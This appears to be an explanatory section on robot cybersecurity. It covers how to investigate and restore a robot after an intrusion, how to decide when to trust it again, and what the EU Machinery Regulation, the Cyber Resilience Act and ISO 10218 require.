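Each of these measures can also delay a necessary stop. When a robot is close to people, its designer should accept some provoked stops, as long as the robot can stop without falling on anyone.

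### Returning the robot to service

After the robot has stopped, someone has to find out what happened, but a restart erases the computer's working memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's code. If the robot is in a safe state, a technician should disconnect it from the network and copy its memory and logs to separate storage before restarting it. A robot that has to restart within a second can't wait for this, so its monitor should continuously keep its own record of the last few minutes.

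The next step is to restore clean software. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the layer below the operating systems can shut down a compromised operating system and load a trusted backup, although they didn't test this function. Restoring one computer may not be enough, because the attacker may also have changed the settings, the software on other chips, or the robot's stored map. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns that a corrupted map can keep causing navigation errors after the intrusion has ended, and can spread to other robots that use the same map store. The owner also has to replace any stolen keys and passwords.

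Someone then has to decide when to trust the robot again. Abdi and colleagues trust the software only for a calculated time after each restart. PAIR requires a trusted update, which is stricter but works only if the update removes the flaw. Neither is enough for most owners, who should also find out how the attacker got in, close that route, and check that the robot passes attestation covering its settings as well as its programs.

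After a repair, a trial at low speed in a fenced area can reveal mistakes such as a wrong calibration. A successful trial is weak evidence that the attacker has gone, because an intruder can wait until it is over. If nobody can tell how the attacker got in, the owner should consider replacing the computer, or at least keep the robot away from people.

### What the rules require

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots sold in the EU as machinery. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation requires machines to log tampering, but not to raise an alarm during an attack.

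The EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) covers connected products more generally and comes closer to requiring detection. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Depending on the risks, products will have to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, though users must be able to opt out. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security.

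The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. The standard is voluntary, so it sets no compliance deadline for all makers, and it doesn't cover household humanoids. The two EU laws and the standard largely let the maker decide, through its risk assessment, whether a robot under attack should stop, sit down or hand over to another controller.
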